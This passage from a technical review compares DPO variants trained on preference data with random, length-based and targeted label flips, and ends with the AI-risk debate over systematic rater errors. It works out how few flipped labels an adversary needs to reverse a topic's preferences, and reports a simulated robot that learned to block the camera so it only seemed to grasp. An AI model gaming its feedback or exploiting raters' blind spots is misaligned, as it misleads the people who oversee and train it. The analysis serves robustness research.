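2. Divide every margin by a median-based estimate of the margins' spread, like the one used for the Huber threshold.
3. Keep the weight at 1 if the scaled margin is above a cut, −c, and lower it otherwise. A weight that falls below the point where the penalty flattens becomes 0.
4. Train again with the new weights and repeat from the second step.

*PLC-DPO* uses a fixed formula instead of a penalty. It subtracts a running average from each margin and divides the result by a running standard deviation. It then computes three shares, one each for the label being correct, the label being flipped and the pair being a tie. The loss mixes DPO, DPO with the label reversed and a term that discourages large margins. When the margin strongly contradicts a label, the loss can therefore push the model away from that label, whereas in R3M the label still pulls the model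 toward it with constant strength. *PLC-DPO* leaves a theory of the method to future work.

RW-DPO has a guarantee that, unlike R3M's, allows a constant share of flipped labels. With a linear reward and true weights of exactly 0 or 1, the estimated direction of the reward weights stays consistent, and the method finds and reverses flips on pairs with large enough margins. But the first fit must point in nearly the right direction, c must shrink towards zero, and the true margins must grow faster than log n. The last condition is hard to interpret outside the theory, because collecting more pairs doesn't make people's preferences stronger. The bound on the direction error also more than triples with each repetition, so the theorem doesn't show that repeating the steps helps.

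### Simulations

Luo and colleagues simulated linear rewards and tuned every method on validation data with clean labels, which developers rarely have. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, the average relative error in the reward weights was 0.632 for DPO, 0.393 for L1-penalised shifts, 0.385 for a single flip rate applied to all labels and 0.381 for RW-DPO. RW-DPO, which estimates a separate weight for every label, was thus hardly better than estimating one flip rate. Random flips in this design shrink the reward weights but don't change their direction, so the other methods estimated the strength of preferences more accurately than DPO but improved the ranking little.

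RW-DPO did better when the flips affected 5% or 10% of the data and were all on clear pairs, those with a true margin of at least 3.5 in absolute value.

| Method | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Flags that were flips | Direction error (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-penalised shifts | 99% | 34.5% | 19% | 0.121 |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15.1% | 35% | 0.111 |
| Discarding the worst-fitting pairs | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 0.095 |
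| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 0.092 |

DPO's direction error was 0.150. The L1 penalty flags many correct labels because it shifts every margin below its threshold, which can be above zero. Discarding the pairs that fit worst was nearly as accurate as RW-DPO, but it did much worse when no labels were flipped, with a relative error of 0.722 against RW-DPO's 0.178.

### The language-model test

Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two passes through 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. The win rates are averages over three training runs.

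| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO are level, and both beat DPO on clean labels even when 30% of their own labels are wrong. It is doubtful that they do this by finding the flips. At 30% flips, RW-DPO flagged only 30% of the flipped labels, and half of its flags fell on correct ones. At 10% flips, three quarters of its flags were wrong. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped and correct labels in proportion to their numbers, as they would by chance, yet its win rate was just as high. (Luo and colleagues recomputed those corrections from the final model, which may by then have fitted many of the flipped labels.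 *PLC-DPO* reports that its flip share ranks a flipped pair above an unflipped one 73% of the time with 20% corruption.)

The win rate is also a weak indicator of how well a model has learned the preferences. At 30% flips, conservative DPO ranked 66.9% of clean test pairs correctly and had the lowest win rate, while RW-DPO ranked 61.2% correctly and had the highest. One possible explanation is that both correction methods move the model further from its starting point. Luo and colleagues note that lowering the weights of contradicted pairs makes the margins grow. More training alone also raised the win rate a lot, since DPO on clean labels won only 37.8% after one pass. In *PLC-DPO*, removing the reversed-label term cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6% on data with no added flips, which also fits this explanation. Running DPO with a smaller β or a higher learning rate would test it,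 but neither paper reports that comparison.

RW-DPO's theory doesn't cover this experiment. With the chosen cut of c = 0.85, the method can reverse a label only if the penalty flattens at a weight above 0.173. Luo and colleagues set that point at 0.005, so no weight can fall below about 0.54, and the method can only give suspicious labels less weight, not reverse them. A second theorem allows a fixed cut but requires that the method be able to reverse labels. For settings like these, Luo and colleagues expect at best a bias on the order of the flip rate. They also updated the weights batch by batch, while the theory assumes a full fit to all the data at each step.

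### Why robust DPO helped this time

Robust DPO beat DPO by 3.5 to 5.5 points here but made no difference in the SymPO experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, although both teams gave Robust DPO the true flip rate and used about 20,000 pairs.

The most likely reason is the length of training, since Nishimori and colleagues trained for only one pass. When every margin is zero, robust DPO's gradient for each label is DPO's gradient divided by the constant 1 − 2ε, and the optimisers commonly used for language models largely cancel constant factors. The two methods should therefore give different results only once margins have grown. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that robust DPO was at most half a point ahead of DPO at any flip rate after one pass, and that its whole lead appeared in the second pass.

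The flip rate also differed. At 30% flips, 20,000 pairs are equivalent to about 3,200 clean pairs, four times as many as at the 40% used in the SymPO experiment. Hölder-DPO's test on OASST1 also used 40% flips, and robust DPO failed to beat DPO there too. The models, judges and β differed as well. The possible sign error in the SymPO baseline remains unresolved. Training robust DPO for two passes at 40% flips would separate the first two explanations.

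## Targeted and systematic corruption

In most of the experiments so far, researchers flipped every label with the same probability, but real errors can cluster on particular topics or kinds of response.

Suppose someone flips 10% of all labels, and every flipped label is on one topic that makes up 15% of the pairs. Two thirds of that topic's labels are then wrong. If all honest judges agree, only a third of the topic's recorded labels favour the better response. The logistic loss and L2 on the probability are both minimised when the model gives that response a probability of 1/3, which is a margin of −0.69. L1 on the probability is minimised at the majority label, which means a probability of 0 and a margin of negative infinity. All three losses therefore train the model to prefer the worse response, and L1 produces the most confident preference.

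Correcting for the overall flip rate makes the estimate slightly worse. Robust DPO with ε = 0.1 turns the recorded 0.33 into (0.33 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.29. Ratings are also vulnerable to targeted corruption, as in the earlier example of an attacker who supplied most of the ratings about one company.

### Local flip rates

The symmetric-loss guarantee assumed that every pair has the same flip rate. If the rate varies with content, flips multiply the weight of each pair under L1 by 1 − 2ε_x, where ε_x is the flip rate for that kind of pair. As long as every rate is below one half, all the weights are positive, and a model that can rank every pair correctly still minimises the loss by doing so. In the example, the topic's flip rate of 2/3 gives it a weight of 1 − 4/3 = −1/3, so training pushes the model away from the correct ranking on that topic.

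A model too simple to recognise the topic would still learn the right preference everywhere. It has to treat the topic like the rest of the data, where the labels are correct, and the total weight is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, the same as with 10% uniform flips. Only a model that can distinguish the topic learns the wrong preference there, so a more capable model may learn this kind of error more faithfully.

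An adversary who sees the labels can reverse a majority with fewer changes. If 60% of honest judges prefer the better response on a topic, changing just over 10% of that topic's labels is enough. Changing 1% of the whole dataset's labels can therefore reverse the majority on a topic that makes up almost 10% of the dataset. If honest judges are unanimous, the same number of changes is enough only for a topic that makes up almost 2%.

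### Flips that depend on the response

Xu and colleagues tested a severe form of feature-dependent corruption. They gave every pair a flip score based on features such as response length, and reversed the label of every pair that scored above 0.8. They tuned the scoring model so that the desired share of pairs scored above this threshold. This reversed all the original labels in one region of the data and none elsewhere.

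A model that learns the labels faithfully should rank pairs backwards in that region and correctly outside it, so its accuracy on clean test pairs would equal the share of those pairs outside the region. The table compares this simple prediction with the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small language model, after training on Golden HH.

| Flipped | Prediction | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
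|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 70% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 72.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.0% | 98.8% |

DPO stays within four points of the prediction throughout. ROPO, whose loss is partly L1 on the probability, does no better. Robust DPO has some advantage at 10% and 20% corruption but none at higher rates. These results are strong evidence that the models learned the reversed preference where the labels were reversed.

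The damage to generated text was larger. Flipping 10% of labels cut DPO's win rate against the model it started from from 87.0% to 34.1%. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 10% more flips could cut the win rate by 30%. On UltraFeedback, though, flipping 40% of labels barely changed DPO's win rate, which went from 67.0% to 64.4%, while its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, close to chance. As in the RW-DPO experiment, the win rate is a poor guide to whether a model has learned the preferences.

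The method that Xu and colleagues propose, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), estimates ε_x by logistic regression on features of the pair and sets the probability of the recorded choice to

(1 − ε_x)σ(m) + ε_xσ(−m).

RW-DPO's formula has the same form, but it estimates a weight for each label separately. FA-DPO pools evidence from all pairs with similar features, which suits errors that follow a regular pattern. When the model scores a pair as a tie, the label's pull is (1 − 2ε_x)/2. The pull is 0.5 for a trusted label (ε_x = 0), zero at ε_x = 0.5 and −0.3 at ε_x = 0.8. A negative pull means that FA-DPO trains the model towards the opposite of the recorded label.

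FA-DPO was also more accurate than DPO on larger models. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, its accuracy was 78.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and 78.5% on Mistral-7B, compared with 65.0% and 62.1% for DPO.

These tests suit FA-DPO well, partly because it fits a logistic model and the flips came from a logistic model of the pair's features. In the tests with added flips, FA-DPO was deliberately limited to using lengths, but length was still informative. An estimator that uses only lengths would not help against an attack on a topic whose answers have ordinary lengths.

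Replacing ε_x with 1 − ε_x and p with 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so "the judges prefer A and most labels are wrong" fits the data as well as "the judges prefer B and most labels are right". The theorems don't show which explanation is right. One shows that FA-DPO recovers the clean preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and the other that it recovers the flip rates if the preferences are accurate. In practice, finding the right explanation depends on the starting model and the order of training. With 20% flips on Golden HH, accuracy was between 96.8% and 98.6% when Xu and colleagues trained the flip model first, and between 77.0% and 85.0% when they didn't.

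### Random flips and length-based flips compared

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compare random and structured flips using the same model, data and number of flips. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with labels flipped either at random or to favour shorter responses. The table gives accuracy on test pairs.

| Method | No flips | 20% random | 20% by length | 40% random | 40% by length |
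|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 57.0% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 58.3% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

At a 10% flip rate, random flips lowered DPO's accuracy by one percentage point, and length-based flips lowered it by almost twelve. DPO's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.3% when length-based flips increased from 10% to 20%, so differences of two or three points may mean little. Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO at every rate of random flips. With length-based flips at 20% or more, its accuracy was below both DPO's and 50%, so it ranked more test pairs incorrectly than correctly.

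Cho and colleagues propose GAPO. At each step, it finds the small change to the model's parameters that would lower the current batch's average margin fastest. It then measures how far each pair's margin would fall under that change. Pairs whose margins would fall furthest get less weight, on the idea that a preference based on a wrong label is more fragile.

The effect on the weights is modest. With 20% random flips, flipped pairs ended the first pass with an average weight 16.9% below that of clean pairs, which reduced their share of the total weight from 20% to about 17%. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as a noise detector.

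They also call GAPO the strongest method under length-based flips, but it only ties with DPO at a 40% flip rate. Some of its lead at lower rates may come from dividing each response's log-probability by its length, which DPO doesn't do, rather than from the weights. This division could matter a lot when the errors depend on length. Training an equal-weight version of GAPO on the same flips would show how much it matters.

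### Giving badly fitting pairs less weight, or more

Dr. DPO is short for "distributionally robustifying DPO", and "robust" has two nearly opposite meanings here. Methods from robust statistics reduce the influence of points that fit badly, on the assumption that they are probably wrong. Distributionally robust training gives more weight to the points that fit worst, because the data may under-represent cases the model will be used on later. It does this by minimising the loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data within some distance of the original.

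Both can be written with one parameter, β′. Worst-case training with the usual (Kullback–Leibler) measure of distance gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(loss/β′). Dr. DPO, which dates from 2024, minimises

−β′ log(mean of exp(−loss/β′)),

where the loss is DPO's. The minus sign inside the exponential reverses the weighting. A pair's weight is proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′), so a label that the model rejects counts for less. Despite its name, Dr. DPO belongs with robust statistics.

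At β′ = 1 it is even closer to the subject of the earlier sections. The expression becomes −log(mean of σ(m)), which is lowest exactly where the average of 1 − σ(m) is lowest. Over a whole dataset, Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 therefore has the same minimiser as L1 on the probability. (Fujisawa and colleagues class Dr. DPO as not redescending, but under this formula a label's pull does fade to zero.)

The table shows how much more strongly a contradicted label at m = −3 pulls than a confirmed one at m = 3. The last column gives the ideal margin for the better response on the topic where two thirds of the labels are wrong.

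| Training | Ratio of pulls | Ideal margin on the corrupted topic |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reweighting, β′ = 1 | 403 | −0.35 |
| DPO | 20 | −0.69 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1 | unlimited, wrong direction |

On that topic, the correct labels fit badly. Dr. DPO gives them less weight, and worst-case training gives them more, though not enough to restore the right order. With uniform flips, the flipped labels fit badly instead, and worst-case training would give them enormous influence.

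This probably explains the length-based results too. A model can easily learn the rule "shorter is better", and after that, the pairs that contradict the rule are mostly correctly labeled pairs in which the longer answer is preferred. Dr. DPO gives these pairs less and less weight. If β′ was near 1, this experiment is the closest available comparison of L1 on the probability with the logistic loss under systematic errors, and L1 performed worse.

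Neither increasing nor decreasing the weight on badly fitting pairs is right in general, because the loss can't show whether such a pair is a mistake or a sincere minority view.

### DPO-PRO

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do go in the worst-case direction, but they don't reweight whole pairs. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that response A is better than B, for example from several annotators' votes. An imaginary adversary can then move q to any p that satisfies

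(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

where ρ sets how far it can go. The adversary always moves q against the model's current opinion. If the model favours A, it lowers the probability that A is better.

Kim and colleagues show that this amounts to adding a penalty to the DPO loss. If m is the model's margin in favour of A, the difference between the losses for the two possible labels is exactly m in size. Unless the adversary runs into 0 or 1, the penalty is therefore

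√(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|,

an L1 penalty on the margin. Like other L1 penalties, it sets small values to exactly zero. With ρ = 0.1, the ideal margin for q = 0.7 falls from 0.85 to 0.22, and any preference between about 35% and 65% has an ideal margin of zero. When q is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. It therefore gives no protection on the usual kind of dataset, with one yes/no label per pair, unless developers first soften the labels.

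In their main test, Kim and colleagues took preference probabilities for UltraFeedback from a reward model and adjusted them to match the effect of uniform label flips at rate α. They then trained a version of Phi-3-mini on the adjusted probabilities. The table gives the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
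|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper says that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level on this measure, but both DPO and Dr. DPO beat it at α = 0.3.

In the last column (α = 0.6), every preference is reversed and every probability lies between 40% and 60%. With ρ = 0.1, the ideal margin is zero for all these probabilities, so DPO-PRO's best result comes from data on which it would ideally learn nothing. That is the right response to reversed labels, but the result is little evidence of how DPO-PRO handles ordinary noise.

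In a second task, a language model designs reward functions for a public health programme. DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons without noise and 63.9% with noise at α = 0.3. Noise is unlikely to have helped that much, so the test may be too variable to rank the methods.

### Errors on close calls

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use "systematic" for a milder kind of error. Besides uniform flips, they study annotators who record the better response with probability σ(αΔ), where Δ is the true difference in reward and α measures how sharply the annotators judge. With α = 0.5, annotators label a pair correctly 73% of the time when Δ = 2, but only 52% when Δ = 0.2.

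The errors depend on the pair, but they never outnumber the correct labels, because σ(αΔ) is above one half whenever Δ is positive. The labels still fit the Bradley–Terry model, with every reward multiplied by α. With enough data, the logistic loss therefore recovers the rewards in the right order and proportions. Uniform flips don't guarantee that, as the earlier example with four responses showed.

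PORT reweights individual tokens (pieces of words) instead of whole pairs. It ranks all tokens in a batch by the probability the model gives them, and reduces the weight at positions where the rejected response's token ranks above the chosen one's. Zhu and colleagues tested it on Anthropic-HH with 40% noise. "Safe" is the share of answers that a separate model classed as safe, and the win rates are based on GPT's judgments.

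| Method | Safe, uniform flips | Safe, close calls | Win rate, uniform flips | Win rate, close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38% | 38% | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 48% | 44% | 61.8% | 58.5% |
| PORT | 53% | 49% | 65.9% | 62.5% |

DPO did equally badly with both kinds of error. Dr. DPO and PORT helped with both, but less with errors on close calls. This makes sense because a wrong label on a close call differs little from the model's prediction, so a reweighting method can't easily detect it.

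PORT's lead may also come from its larger token weights. With Zhu and colleagues' settings, every token's weight is between about 1.1 and 2.0, compared with 1 in DPO. This is much like training with a β about 50% larger, so DPO with a larger β would be a useful control.

### Guarantees against an adaptive adversary

None of these experiments includes an adaptive adversary like the one Mandal and colleagues assume. They prove guarantees against it in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. In their setting, each comparison is between two sequences of up to H actions, and the reward for an action is a weighted sum of d features.

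Their simplest algorithm estimates the reward weights by trimmed maximum likelihood, which resembles the trimmed mean:

1. Filter out comparisons with abnormal features.
2. Keep the fraction 1 − ε of the remaining comparisons that fit the current weights best.
3. Refit the weights to those by maximum likelihood, and repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.

A corruption-resistant learning algorithm then finds a policy that does well under the estimated reward. The guarantee limits how far this policy's true reward can fall below that of the best policy. How this limit depends on ε changes with the data's coverage, meaning how much the recorded behaviour varies in the directions that matter.

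| Coverage of the data | Loss of reward grows like | Reduction in the limit if ε falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons vary in every direction | almost ε | somewhat under 100-fold |
| Comparisons cover the directions the target policy needs | ε^(1/4) | about 3-fold |
| The same, with a further condition on the policy's average features | √ε | 10-fold |

The middle row is the weakest partly because its algorithm can measure only how good a reward estimate's best policy is, and has to infer from many such measurements how to change the estimate. For the last row, Mandal and colleagues built a learning algorithm that also returns the direction in which to change the estimate.

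In every row, one part of the limit shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but another part, which depends on ε, remains. No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose 15% of comparisons are between a response that mentions some company and one that doesn't, and the mention is worth either +1 or −1 in true reward. Honest labels favour the mention 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. By changing about 3.5% of all the labels, an adversary can turn either case into an even split. The two datasets then look the same, however many comparisons they contain, so any estimate is off by at least 1 in one of the cases.

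With smaller budgets, the unavoidable error in this kind of example is about 4ε/s, where s is the share of comparisons that involve the feature. An adversary who corrupts 1% of the labels can hide an effect of 0.27 on a topic with 15% of the data, or 0.8 on a topic with 5%. The limit in the first row of the table follows the same pattern, since it is proportional to ε/ξ, where ξ measures coverage.

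Trimming doesn't solve the problem of the corrupted topic described at the start of this section. Suppose honest judges are unanimous and the algorithm may discard 10% of the labels. It can discard all the wrong labels and fit the rest perfectly. But it can equally well discard the correct third of the topic's labels, which is only 5% of the data, and fit the wrong ones perfectly.

Mandal and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring ξ to be at least 5ε. This is a demanding condition for a reward model. With a single action and feature vectors of length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 4/d, so ε can be at most 0.8/d. With 1,000 features, that allows fewer than one corrupted comparison in a thousand. Their experiments are simulations in a grid world, and they leave fine-tuning language models to future work.

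### The dispute over random and systematic errors

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what neural networks' tolerance of wrong labels implies for training on human judgements. Networks have learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty wrong labels for every correct one. Optimists argue from such results that human raters' errors should make AI systems slightly worse but not dangerous.

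Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that human errors are regular and predictable. A model that predicts human ratings perfectly must also predict the mistakes, and a system that maximises the predicted rating will select for responses that people overrate. Paul Christiano had described an extreme case in 2015, in which a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A perfect predictor of human labels might well call it an apple.

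A milder version of this has already happened. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

Optimists reply that this robot learned everything from the feedback, while a language model gets most of its abilities from earlier training on text. RLHF then changes the model only a little, with a penalty to limit how far it drifts. They point to OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising text, where people preferred summaries from a model that had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. Beyond that distance, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. On this view, developers can find the turning point by experiment and stop there.

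Pessimists answer that the penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but not in which direction. A model trained on much of the internet has already learned a lot about how people are fooled, so it may not have to move far to produce a response that exploits a rater's blind spot.

The digit experiments can't support the optimists' first step, because their result depends on the correct answer remaining the most common label. If twenty labels drawn at random from all ten digits are added to each correct label, each digit gains two on average, so the correct digit has three of the 21 labels and every other digit has two. A systematic error can make a wrong answer the most common one for some kinds of input, and a model that fits the data well will then learn the error. DPO showed this difference when length-based flips of 10% of the labels did more harm than random flips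 of 40%.

It is still unclear how much damage systematic errors do to a deployed system. The experiments with length-based flips found worse rankings and lower win rates after ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't test what a much more capable system would do with a flawed reward. Developers can also look for errors that are regular enough for a model to learn. If trusted judges repeat 30 comparisons on the corrupted topic, they will find about 20 wrong labels. If they repeat 30 comparisons from the whole dataset, they will find only about three, which may not suggest a pattern. The check therefore works best when developers already suspect the right topic.
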